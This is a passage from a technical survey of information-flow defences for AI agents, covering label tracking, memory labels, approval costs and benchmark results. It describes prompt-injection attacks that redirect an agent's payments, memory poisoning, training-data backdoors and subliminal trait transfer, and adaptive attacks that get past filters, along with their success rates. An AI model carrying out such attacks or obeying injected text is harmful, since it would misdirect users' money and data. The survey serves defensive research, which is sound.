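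If the whole context had a single label, the mail assistant couldn't pay the plumber after reading the morning's email. RTBAS's screener should mark the emails as irrelevant to the payment. The program then hides them, labels the step trusted and allows the payment.

A stranger who deceives the screener gains little. If the screener wrongly treats the stranger's email as relevant, the step becomes untrusted and the program asks the user before paying. If it wrongly treats the email as irrelevant, the model never sees it. Zhong and colleagues therefore argue that the screener's mistakes can make the agent less useful but can't compromise security. The untrusted text still influences which label the program chooses, as it does in Siddiqui and colleagues' method.

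The team tried two screeners. One was a language model that read the conversation and listed the relevant parts. The other was a small neural network that used attention scores from an open model, and it was right 81% of the time on test data. The team trained the network on examples from AgentDojo, the benchmark also used for the main evaluation, so the network's results there may not carry over to other tasks.

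With GPT-4o as the agent, RTBAS blocked every AgentDojo attack that violated the policy. One attack did not violate it because the injected text was in something the user had written, which was labeled trusted. Without attacks, the language-model screener lowered task completion by 10% and the attention screener by 7.4%. The losses were greatest on the Slack tasks, where the agents completed only 22% and 33%. Many of those tasks require the agent to read an untrusted website and act on what it finds, so no choice of relevant text could make the action trusted. The program also refused every doubtful call in these tests, though a real user could have approved some.

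A second test used 37 shopping, banking and travel tasks involving private data. The language-model screener caused an unnecessary approval request in 3 tasks and missed a necessary one in 4. The attention screener's counts were 6 and 4. The missed requests didn't leak private data, because the program had hidden it and the agent continued without it.

The screeners were less accurate at identifying exactly which private data a call used. The language model was correct about 70% of the time. The attention screener was correct 57.3% of the time, barely better than the 56.7% from assuming that every call uses all the private data. Exact labels matter when a user has to approve the call, because they may be willing to send an airline their card number but not their social security number.

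### NeuroTaint: reconstructing flows after the run

Cai and colleagues built NeuroTaint, a tool that examines an agent's log after the agent has finished. It looks for paths from untrusted sources to sensitive tool calls in two stages. The first stage compares the source's text with the call's arguments. It can do this by planting a random code in the source and looking for it later, by searching for shared strings, or by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings.

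If the first stage finds nothing, NeuroTaint checks whether the source influenced the agent's decision to make the call. It replaces the source with a neutral sentence and asks a language model whether the agent would still have made the call. Both the answer and its confidence score are the model's estimates. When there are several sources, NeuroTaint replaces them one at a time, so it could miss the influence of two emails if either alone would have caused the call.

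Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on their own benchmark of 400 scenarios in 20 agent frameworks. Half of the scenarios contained a flow. NeuroTaint found 187 of the 200 flows and raised 16 false alarms, for a precision of 0.921 and a recall of 0.935. In ten of the 13 missed flows, repeated rewording or a delay between storing and using the text had weakened the link to the source. In the other three, the source had changed the agent's decision but left almost no trace in the call. Most of the false alarms involved outputs on the same topic as the source, or facts that the model already knew.

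Cai and colleagues' version of FIDES found 108 flows, missed 92 and raised 106 false alarms. The false alarms are unsurprising, because a rule based on possible influence has to flag some harmless cases. The missed flows are harder to explain from FIDES's design, since a join over the labels of everything the model has read can't miss a flow within one session if the source is labeled correctly. But Cai and colleagues describe their version as looking for known paths between tools, which is a different rule.

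NeuroTaint is useful for investigating what happened, but it can't replace a check before a payment because it reads the log only after the money has been sent.

### Models that separate instructions from data

Another approach is to make the model itself treat data differently from instructions. StruQ, SecAlign and Instruction Hierarchy do this through special formatting, training, or both. ASIDE (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) changes how the model represents its input. It rotates the list of numbers for each data token by 90 degrees, which in two dimensions turns (3, 1) into (−1, 3). The word "pay" therefore enters the model as one list when the user writes it and as another when it comes from an email.

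The rotation resembles a label, since the surrounding program applies it according to where the text came from. But the first attention step can mix values from the email with values from the user's request, and no rule makes the result carry the rotation. The model has only learned in training that it usually shouldn't obey rotated text. This makes many injections less likely to work, but an attacker can look for one that still does. Zhong and colleagues make the same objection to trained defences in general, because they still depend on the model to ignore malicious text.

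A model that obeyed its user perfectly would also not satisfy noninterference. An assistant that summarises an email has to let the email affect its output, and a false invoice can mislead it without containing a command. Training a model to ignore injected commands can still reduce how many forbidden calls an agent attempts, so its flow policy blocks it less often.

### Training data carries no label at run time

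Every output depends on the model's weights as well as its context, and the weights depend on the training data. Much of that data usually comes from public websites that anyone can edit or create. After training, no part of the model corresponds to a particular document, so a program can't look up which documents affected an answer or exclude a document without retraining the model.

A small amount of malicious data can change how a model behaves. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters and added documents that taught them to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. About 250 documents were enough at every size, although the largest model saw more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. For the largest, the malicious documents made up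 about 0.00016% of the training data. Adding more clean data therefore doesn't necessarily dilute an attack, though producing gibberish is fairly harmless, and 250 documents might not be enough to teach a model to do something like steal money.

Kim and colleagues classify model poisoning as an insider attack, and their survey treats insiders as the most powerful but least practical kind of attacker. This seems to understate how practical it is to poison a model through public web pages, since the attacker only needs to publish documents that a developer later collects.

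Filtering the data by content may not help either. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it generate sequences of numbers. They filtered the sequences so that only numbers remained, then trained a second model on them. The second model began to prefer owls too, and in other experiments harmful tendencies passed between models in the same way. The effect generally appeared only when both models had started from the same base model.

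The number sequences would have passed any validator that looked for mentions of owls. A label based on origin would have worked better, because the sequences would have inherited the first model's label however harmless they looked. A developer could apply this rule during training by recording each dataset's origin and giving the finished model the join of the datasets' labels.

For a large general-purpose model, that join provides very little information. The training data is certain to include at least one untrusted web page, so the model and everything it produces are untrusted (U). Most agent designs avoid this conclusion by assuming that the model is trusted. Costa and colleagues, for example, treat the model as part of the agent's trusted configuration. In information-flow terms, this assumption endorses the entire training set without a validator.

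A label on the whole model can still support some useful rules. Suppose a company trains a model further on confidential documents. The model's outputs may contain material from any of them, so only people who may read every document should receive them. If there are thousands of documents, there may be no such person. The company would do better to keep such documents out of the weights and have the program add them to the context when they are needed, and only if the user has permission to read them.

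An integrity label can similarly determine where a model's outputs may go. A company might let a model from a little-known supplier draft text but require a validator to check its outputs before they reach a payment tool. However, the label applies equally to every answer, so it can't be used to identify the one answer in a million that a poisoned document caused.

### One sentence from Monday to Thursday

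Many agents save notes in a database for use in later conversations. TACIT's classified values keep their protection from one turn to the next because the program that holds them is still running. A note in a database remains after the program ends, so its label has to be stored there too.

Suppose that on Monday a stranger emails the user: "Your plumber has a new account, ending in 7781." The user asks the assistant to read the mail, check the bank records and make notes about regular bills. On Thursday, in a new conversation, the user asks it to pay the plumber. The labels should change as follows:

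| Event | Label of the new text | Context afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Monday: the user's request arrives | (T, L) | (T, L) |
| The assistant reads the stranger's email | (U, L) | (U, L) |
| It reads the record of the plumber's last bill | (U, H) | (U, H) |
| It saves "Plumber: 120 euros, account ending 7781" | (U, H) | (U, H) |
| Thursday: the user asks it to pay the plumber | (T, L) | (T, L) |
| It retrieves the note | (U, H) | (U, H) |
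| It tries to pay account 7781 | (U, H) | Payment refused |

If the database stores only the text, the last two rows change. The system treats the retrieved note as the assistant's own writing, so the context stays trusted and the assistant pays the stranger. Thursday's context contains no email, so a filter that checks incoming mail for injections has nothing to examine.

The note has to inherit the join of its sources' labels because a summary changes the wording of its sources without removing their influence. The assistant may have copied the account number from the email, or it may have left that number out and only dropped the old one. A program can't reliably tell which happened from the text, as NeuroTaint's missed flows show. But it can check what was in the context when the model wrote the note, so it should record the label then.

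A useful record might look like this:

```
text:      "Plumber: 120 euros, account ending 7781"
label:     (U, H)
writers:   user, bank, stranger
readers:   user
sources:   email 4127, bank record 88
context:   (U, H)      # when the assistant decided to save it
```

The last line covers the decision to save the note. If the stranger's email persuaded the assistant to save a trusted sentence, the sentence would be accurate, but its presence in memory would still depend on the stranger. Costa and colleagues therefore give stored data the same label as the tool's result, which already includes the label of the decision to make the call. *SPA* (2026) describes an agent that keeps data between requests, and it has a matching rule for retrieval. The program joins an item's stored label with the program-counter label, so a retrieved note is at least as restricted as the decision to retrieve it.

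The list of sources helps somebody check a note. *From Agent Traces to Trust* distinguishes what influenced an action from what the survey calls evidence for it. For example, a false memory can cause a payment without justifying it. The sources let the user look up the email behind the account number, and if the email is fraudulent, a program can find every other note derived from it.

Cai and colleagues implemented persistent labels in NeuroTaint, which stores the labels next to the saved text and restores them on retrieval. In one of their test cases, an agent that uses the memory system Mem0 saves a confidential forecast of a project's revenue. Three days later, in a new session, it retrieves the forecast and puts it in a report. NeuroTaint can trace the report back to the original document, but their version of FIDES had lost the label by the second session. Costa and colleagues' rule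 would have preserved the label if the database had kept labels. Even with stored labels, NeuroTaint found only seven of the ten flows in the Mem0 scenarios, because it still had to determine whether the retrieved text had affected the final call.

Attacks on agents' memory have worked well in experiments. *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang et al., 2024) reports an average success rate above 80% with less than 0.1% of an agent's memory or reference documents corrupted. A later attack, MINJA, planted malicious records through ordinary requests to the agent, without direct access to its database.

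### How labels pile up

Stored labels spread quickly when agents summarise their own notes. Suppose 5% of an agent's notes are untrusted, and each weekly summary draws on ten notes chosen independently. The chance that all ten are trusted is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

so about 40% of the weekly summaries are untrusted. If a longer summary then combines ten weekly ones, the chance that it is trusted falls to

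0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006

and more than 99% of these summaries are untrusted. Secrecy labels have the same problem, since each new source can only shrink the set of people allowed to read the result.

A note doesn't become more trustworthy with age, and deleting the original email doesn't remove its influence. A program can slow the spread by keeping separate summaries for trusted and untrusted notes, or by saving the original notes so it can write a new summary from the trusted ones alone. It can also return an untrusted note as a hidden variable, as FIDES does with tool results. A validator can check facts that fit a fixed format, such as a date or a known contact, before the agent saves them.

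Searching the memory creates another flow, because untrusted notes can affect which trusted notes are retrieved. Agents usually retrieve the few notes closest in meaning to the current request. Suppose the assistant retrieves five, and one trusted note reads "Call the plumber before paying a new account." An attacker who gets five notes about plumbers into the database can push that note out of the results. If the untrusted notes are then hidden, the context looks trusted, but the attacker has still removed the warning. A strict rule would give the search result the join of the labels of every note the search could have returned. Searching trusted and untrusted notes separately prevents the flow.

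Deletion creates the same problem as the skipped assignment that CaMeL missed. If an email leads the assistant to delete the warning, no text remains to carry an untrusted label. The program has to check the decision when it happens and block an untrusted context from deleting or overwriting a trusted note.

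## What do flow policies cost in completed tasks, approvals and policy writing?

When a flow policy blocks an action, the task can fail, a person can approve the action, or a developer can loosen the policy. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes an agent that sorts bug reports and can correct typing errors in a project's files. Suppose a stranger reports a misspelt word. The report is untrusted and `write_file` doesn't accept untrusted data, so the program blocks the correction and the mistake stays. If the developer has turned on approvals, a maintainer instead sees a prompt that names the tool and the label that caused the block, and can allow the call. The developer could also change the policy to let `write_file` accept untrusted data. The agent would then fix the word by itself, but a malicious report could get it to rewrite the project's build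 settings.

### Counting approvals

Tests of flow control usually count every blocked action as a failure and compare the result with an undefended agent that never has to ask for approval. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that this comparison is unfair, because real products ask users to approve some actions. GitHub Copilot Chat in VS Code, for example, runs read-only tools without asking but needs the user's approval for others. A flow policy can remove some of these requests, since the program has to ask only about calls that violate the policy.

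They propose two measures. Let v(τ) be the number of calls in a run τ that violate the policy. For n tasks,

approval load = Σ v(τᵢ), summed over the completed tasks

TCR@k = (number of tasks completed with v(τᵢ) ≤ k) / n

TCR stands for task completion rate. If an agent attempts four tasks and completes three of them, using 0, 1 and 3 approvals, its approval load is 4. Its TCR@0 is 25%, its TCR@1 is 50%, and its completion rate with unlimited approvals is 75%.

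### A planner that knows the policy

The model in FIDES isn't given the policies that the program enforces, so it may taint its context by opening a hidden variable that it didn't need to read. Kolluri and several of FIDES's other designers built Prudentia to avoid this. Prudentia adds each tool's policy to its description and gives the model the current label of its context. Before opening a variable, the model has to state why it needs the text and list the calls it plans to make next. The enforcement code stays the same, so a bad plan can lead to extra approvals but can't bypass the policy.

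The model can also ask the user to endorse a text instead of approving each later call. If an email lists ten jobs that each need a consequential tool call, endorsing the email once replaces ten approvals. The model can skip the question when no consequential call will follow. In one test, the user wanted a summary of some appointments and a password reset link. The agent opened the untrusted text without asking, because it only had to show the user the answers.

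The team compared four agents on AgentDojo. The basic agent asks before every consequential call, and "basic with labels" asks only when a call violates the policy. The figures are averages over five repetitions:

| Model | Agent | Completed, unlimited approvals (%) | Completed, no approvals (%) | Approval load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Basic | 70.1 | 32.8 | 48.6 |
| | Basic with labels | 70.1 | 42.5 | 34.6 |
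| | FIDES | 75.7 | 53.2 | 36.8 |
| | Prudentia | 73.2 | 59.4 | 19.2 |
| GPT-5 | Basic | 72.3 | 35.1 | 52.0 |
| | Basic with labels | 72.3 | 43.4 | 40.4 |
| | FIDES | 78.9 | 57.1 | 41.3 |
| | Prudentia | 80.0 | 72.7 | 7.3 |

With GPT-5, Prudentia needed about one approval for every 11 tasks it completed, while the basic agent needed about three for every four. The advantage depends on the model. With the older GPT-4o, Prudentia had a higher load than FIDES (23.8 against 7.8) and completed fewer tasks without approvals. The load is an imperfect measure because it counts only completed tasks, and an agent can lower it by failing more often.

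Running Prudentia with GPT-4o cost 4 to 6 US cents per task, four to ten times as much as the basic agent with labels, although the team hadn't tried to reduce the cost.

No users took part in these tests. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that a person would approve every call in a successful run and stop any call that came from an attack, though they acknowledge that users tired of prompts may be less careful. Endorsement reduces the number of prompts but makes each one matter more. If a stranger had slipped an eleventh job into the email, a user approving each job individually would have had a separate chance to notice it, whereas one endorsement would have covered the whole list.

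Prudentia did best on WASP, a benchmark in which agents comment or vote on simulated GitLab and Reddit pages. It needed no approvals, and no attack succeeded. Attacks diverted the basic agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and site. But these tasks never require the agent to read what strangers have written, so they are the easiest case for a flow policy.

### PACE: checking what the user authorised

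Another way to avoid needless blocks is to check whether the user's request covers the action. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, combine this with a flow check. Just before each tool call, PACE does two things:

1. **Path check.** It traces where the arguments came from. If untrusted or secret data leads to an unsafe effect, it looks for the cheapest way to break the connection, which is usually to block the call.
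2. **Effect check.** It lists what the call would do and compares this with permissions that ordinary code has derived from the user's request. Nothing the model writes can add a permission.

Suppose the user asks the assistant to pay the plumber's emailed invoice. The amount comes from an email, so the path check proposes blocking the payment. The effect check accepts the payment if the request covers that payee and amount. When the two checks disagree, the strict version of PACE keeps the block. The version that Li and colleagues tested can restore the call, but their theorem about separating untrusted data from unsafe effects doesn't cover restored calls.

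They tested PACE on eight benchmarks, including *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026), which has 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life. An agent can't plan these tasks fully in advance. For example, it may discover at the checkout that it has to log in first. Only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require this kind of replanning, so AgentDojo is kinder to systems such as CaMeL that write the whole program first. The table gives percentages, with attack success for the most effective group of attacks:

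| Benchmark and model | Completed: undefended | CaMeL | PACE | Attacks: undefended | CaMeL | PACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, Qwen-3.8-27B | 62.6 | 35.1 | 59.7 | 48.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| AgentDojo, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 75.7 | 60.0 | 75.3 | 99.8 | 28.1 | 5.1 |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.6 Luna | 73.8 | 57.0 | 72.1 | 100.0 | 36.1 | 8.1 |
| AgentDyn, Qwen-3.8-27B | 63.4 | 0.0 | 60.5 | 32.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
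| AgentDyn, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 65.0 | 3.8 | 63.6 | 19.5 | 5.5 | 0.1 |
| AgentDyn, GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.8 | 0.0 | 73.6 | 19.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Across the eight benchmarks, PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for lowest in another 14. It lowered task completion by at most three percentage points. It protected least well against one set of attacks from the InjecAgent benchmark, 30.8% of which succeeded with GPT-5.6 Luna. None of 30 attacks adapted to the defence succeeded, compared with 21 of 30 against the undefended agent. With so few cases, the true success rate against PACE could be as high as 11%.

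Li and colleagues also turned PACE's parts on and off in 1,167 test cases with the Qwen model. The path check alone lowered completion from 76.8% to 13.6% on the AgentDojo cases and from 66.7% to zero on the AgentDyn cases. With the effect check alone, completion was 64.6% on AgentDojo and 36.7% on AgentDyn, and attacks succeeded 0% and 1.7% of the time, respectively. Most of PACE's usefulness therefore comes from checking the user's authority, and a strict flow rule would have prevented most tasks from being completed. The full system completed 33.3% of these AgentDyn cases, half the undefended rate. This subset has a different mix of tasks from the full benchmark, but the result suggests that the three-point figure may not hold for other workloads.

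### Tests by other teams

A defence that does well against a fixed list of attacks can still fail against an attacker who adapts. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on AgentDojo's banking, Slack and travel tasks with attacks adapted to each defence. The injection filter PIGuard stopped every fixed attack but let through 28.0% of the adapted ones when the agent used GPT-4o-mini.

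CaMeL and Progent held up better. In Progent, a language model writes rules about which tools and arguments a task may use, and ordinary code enforces them. The table gives percentages, with attack success for the adapted attacks:

| Model | Completed: undefended | CaMeL | Progent | Attacks: undefended | CaMeL | Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7 | 26.3 | 63.2 | 52.4 | 0.0 | 7.7 |
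| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2 | 52.6 | 73.7 | 8.7 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2 | 28.1 | 57.9 | 34.7 | 0.3 | 3.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.5 | 38.6 | 78.9 | 16.5 | 0.5 | 4.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2 | 40.4 | 63.2 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

CaMeL allowed almost no attacks but completed 25 to 51 percentage points fewer tasks than the undefended agent. Progent reduced task completion much less on these tasks. On AgentDyn, however, it completed only 6.7% of tasks with GPT-4o-mini and 1.7% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 46.7% and 36.7% for the undefended agents. *AgentDyn* attributes this drop to the difficulty of writing accurate rules for a larger set of tools.

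The AutoDojo team includes designers of three of the other defences it tested, including PIGuard, but nobody who designed CaMeL or Progent. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) also tested Progent independently in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. Progent reduced the success rate of fixed attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an adapted attack succeeded 2.6% of the time. They used one small model and one kind of attack, so their results add only a little evidence.

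Published results differ on how well CaMeL and FIDES stop attacks. In the PACE tests, attacks on AgentDojo succeeded against CaMeL 28.1% and 36.1% of the time with two of the models, while AutoDojo's highest figure was 1.8%. On WASP, Li and colleagues report attack success between 23.8% and 40.5% against FIDES, but Kolluri and colleagues say it performs about as well as Prudentia, which allowed no attacks. The teams used different models and attacks, which may explain part of the difference. They may also have configured the systems differently, since both enforce whatever labels and policies they receive.

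### Who writes the labels?

A flow policy requires someone to state what each tool reads, writes and reveals. Many agents now get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets an agent discover and call tools on outside servers. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a gateway that adds labels to existing MCP servers. For each tool, a developer has to define the structure of its results, write a function that computes the results' labels, and write or choose a policy.

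GitHub's MCP server can label its results, and its documentation on pkg.go.dev lists separate labelling functions for file contents, issues, commits, collaborator lists and other results. According to Microsoft, files and issues from public repositories are labelled public and untrusted, while those from private repositories are labelled private and trusted. This rule is easy to apply, but if a colleague copies a stranger's bug report into a private repository, that text becomes trusted without passing through a validator.

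RLBox's programmers needed about two days per library, and the compiler flagged each place that needed a check. A developer who forgets to label an agent's tool gets no such error. RLBox taints everything from a sandboxed library by default, but Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, treats an unlabelled tool as trusted and public. Narisetty and colleagues stress that every labelling scheme depends on whoever assigns the initial labels. Microsoft has asked developers whether unlabelled tools should count as untrusted instead. Someone would then notice a forgotten label because it would cause an unnecessary block, whereas under the current default it leaves a security hole that goes unnoticed.

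Developers could save work by using MCP's optional annotations, which state whether a tool only reads data, contacts the outside world or can destroy something. Microsoft suggests allowing read-only tools that don't contact the outside world and asking the user before running destructive ones. But *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) found that only 325 of 1,856 tools had any annotations.

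Written descriptions are more common but often wrong. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, used a language model to compare descriptions with code for 19,200 tools. They found mismatches in 1,907 tools (9.9%), and 35% of the 2,214 servers had at least one mismatch. One tool described as providing weather forecasts looked up exchange rates. Another 11.3% of the tools had no description.

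The researchers checked 400 of the model's judgements by hand. Of 200 tools it had flagged, eight were fine, and of 200 it had passed, five had mismatches. If those error rates hold for the whole collection, about 2,200 tools (11.5%) have mismatches.

Many of these errors wouldn't break a flow policy, including the most common kind, a description that promises more than the tool does. About a quarter of the mismatches are more serious because the tool has an undeclared side effect, such as changing stored data or sending data elsewhere. Shi and colleagues give the example of a weather tool that also reports each search to an analytics service. A developer who trusted its description would treat it as a forecast source and put no restriction on what the agent sends to it. If the agent then looked up the weather for a confidential meeting, the tool would send the meeting's city to the analytics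 service even though every label check had passed.

Parameter descriptions have similar problems. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) examined 10,831 MCP servers and found that 3,449 gave the wrong meaning for a parameter and 3,093 didn't describe what a tool returns. Someone writing a policy that checks the recipient of a message, for example, needs to know which parameter contains the recipient.

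### What has shipped

Label tracking has reached some products, mostly as an experimental option. Other products rely on filters or confirmation prompts, which don't track where data came from:

| Product | What it does | Kind of control |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Labels data and checks policies before tool calls | Label tracking, experimental |
| GitHub Copilot CLI | Keeps one label for the whole context and checks some GitHub tools | Label tracking, experimental |
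| GitHub MCP server | Adds labels to results if the developer turns this on | Labels that another program must enforce |
| GitHub MCP server | Looks for passwords and keys in tool calls | Filter |
| GitHub Copilot Chat, OpenAI Codex, Anthropic's computer use | Ask the user before consequential actions | Confirmation |

The filter, which GitHub (2025) announced, blocks a call to a public repository if the call contains a recognisable secret, though most users can override the block. It would catch a password but not a confidential sales figure. The last row follows Kolluri and colleagues' description of these products, which doesn't rule out that a product that asks for confirmation also tracks labels internally.

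Microsoft released the Agent Framework feature in May 2026, with hidden variables and a quarantined model turned on by default. In Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line coding assistant, users have to turn label tracking on, and it doesn't yet cover all of GitHub's tools or any other MCP server.

Labels can also make a confirmation prompt more useful. In an example from Microsoft, Alex asks an agent to answer his unanswered email. Priya has sent him a preview of the quarterly sales figures, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see them yet, has also emailed him. Once the agent has read both messages, only Alex may read what it writes next, so the program must ask Alex before letting it reply to Marco. Alex can then see from the prompt that Marco would learn something new.
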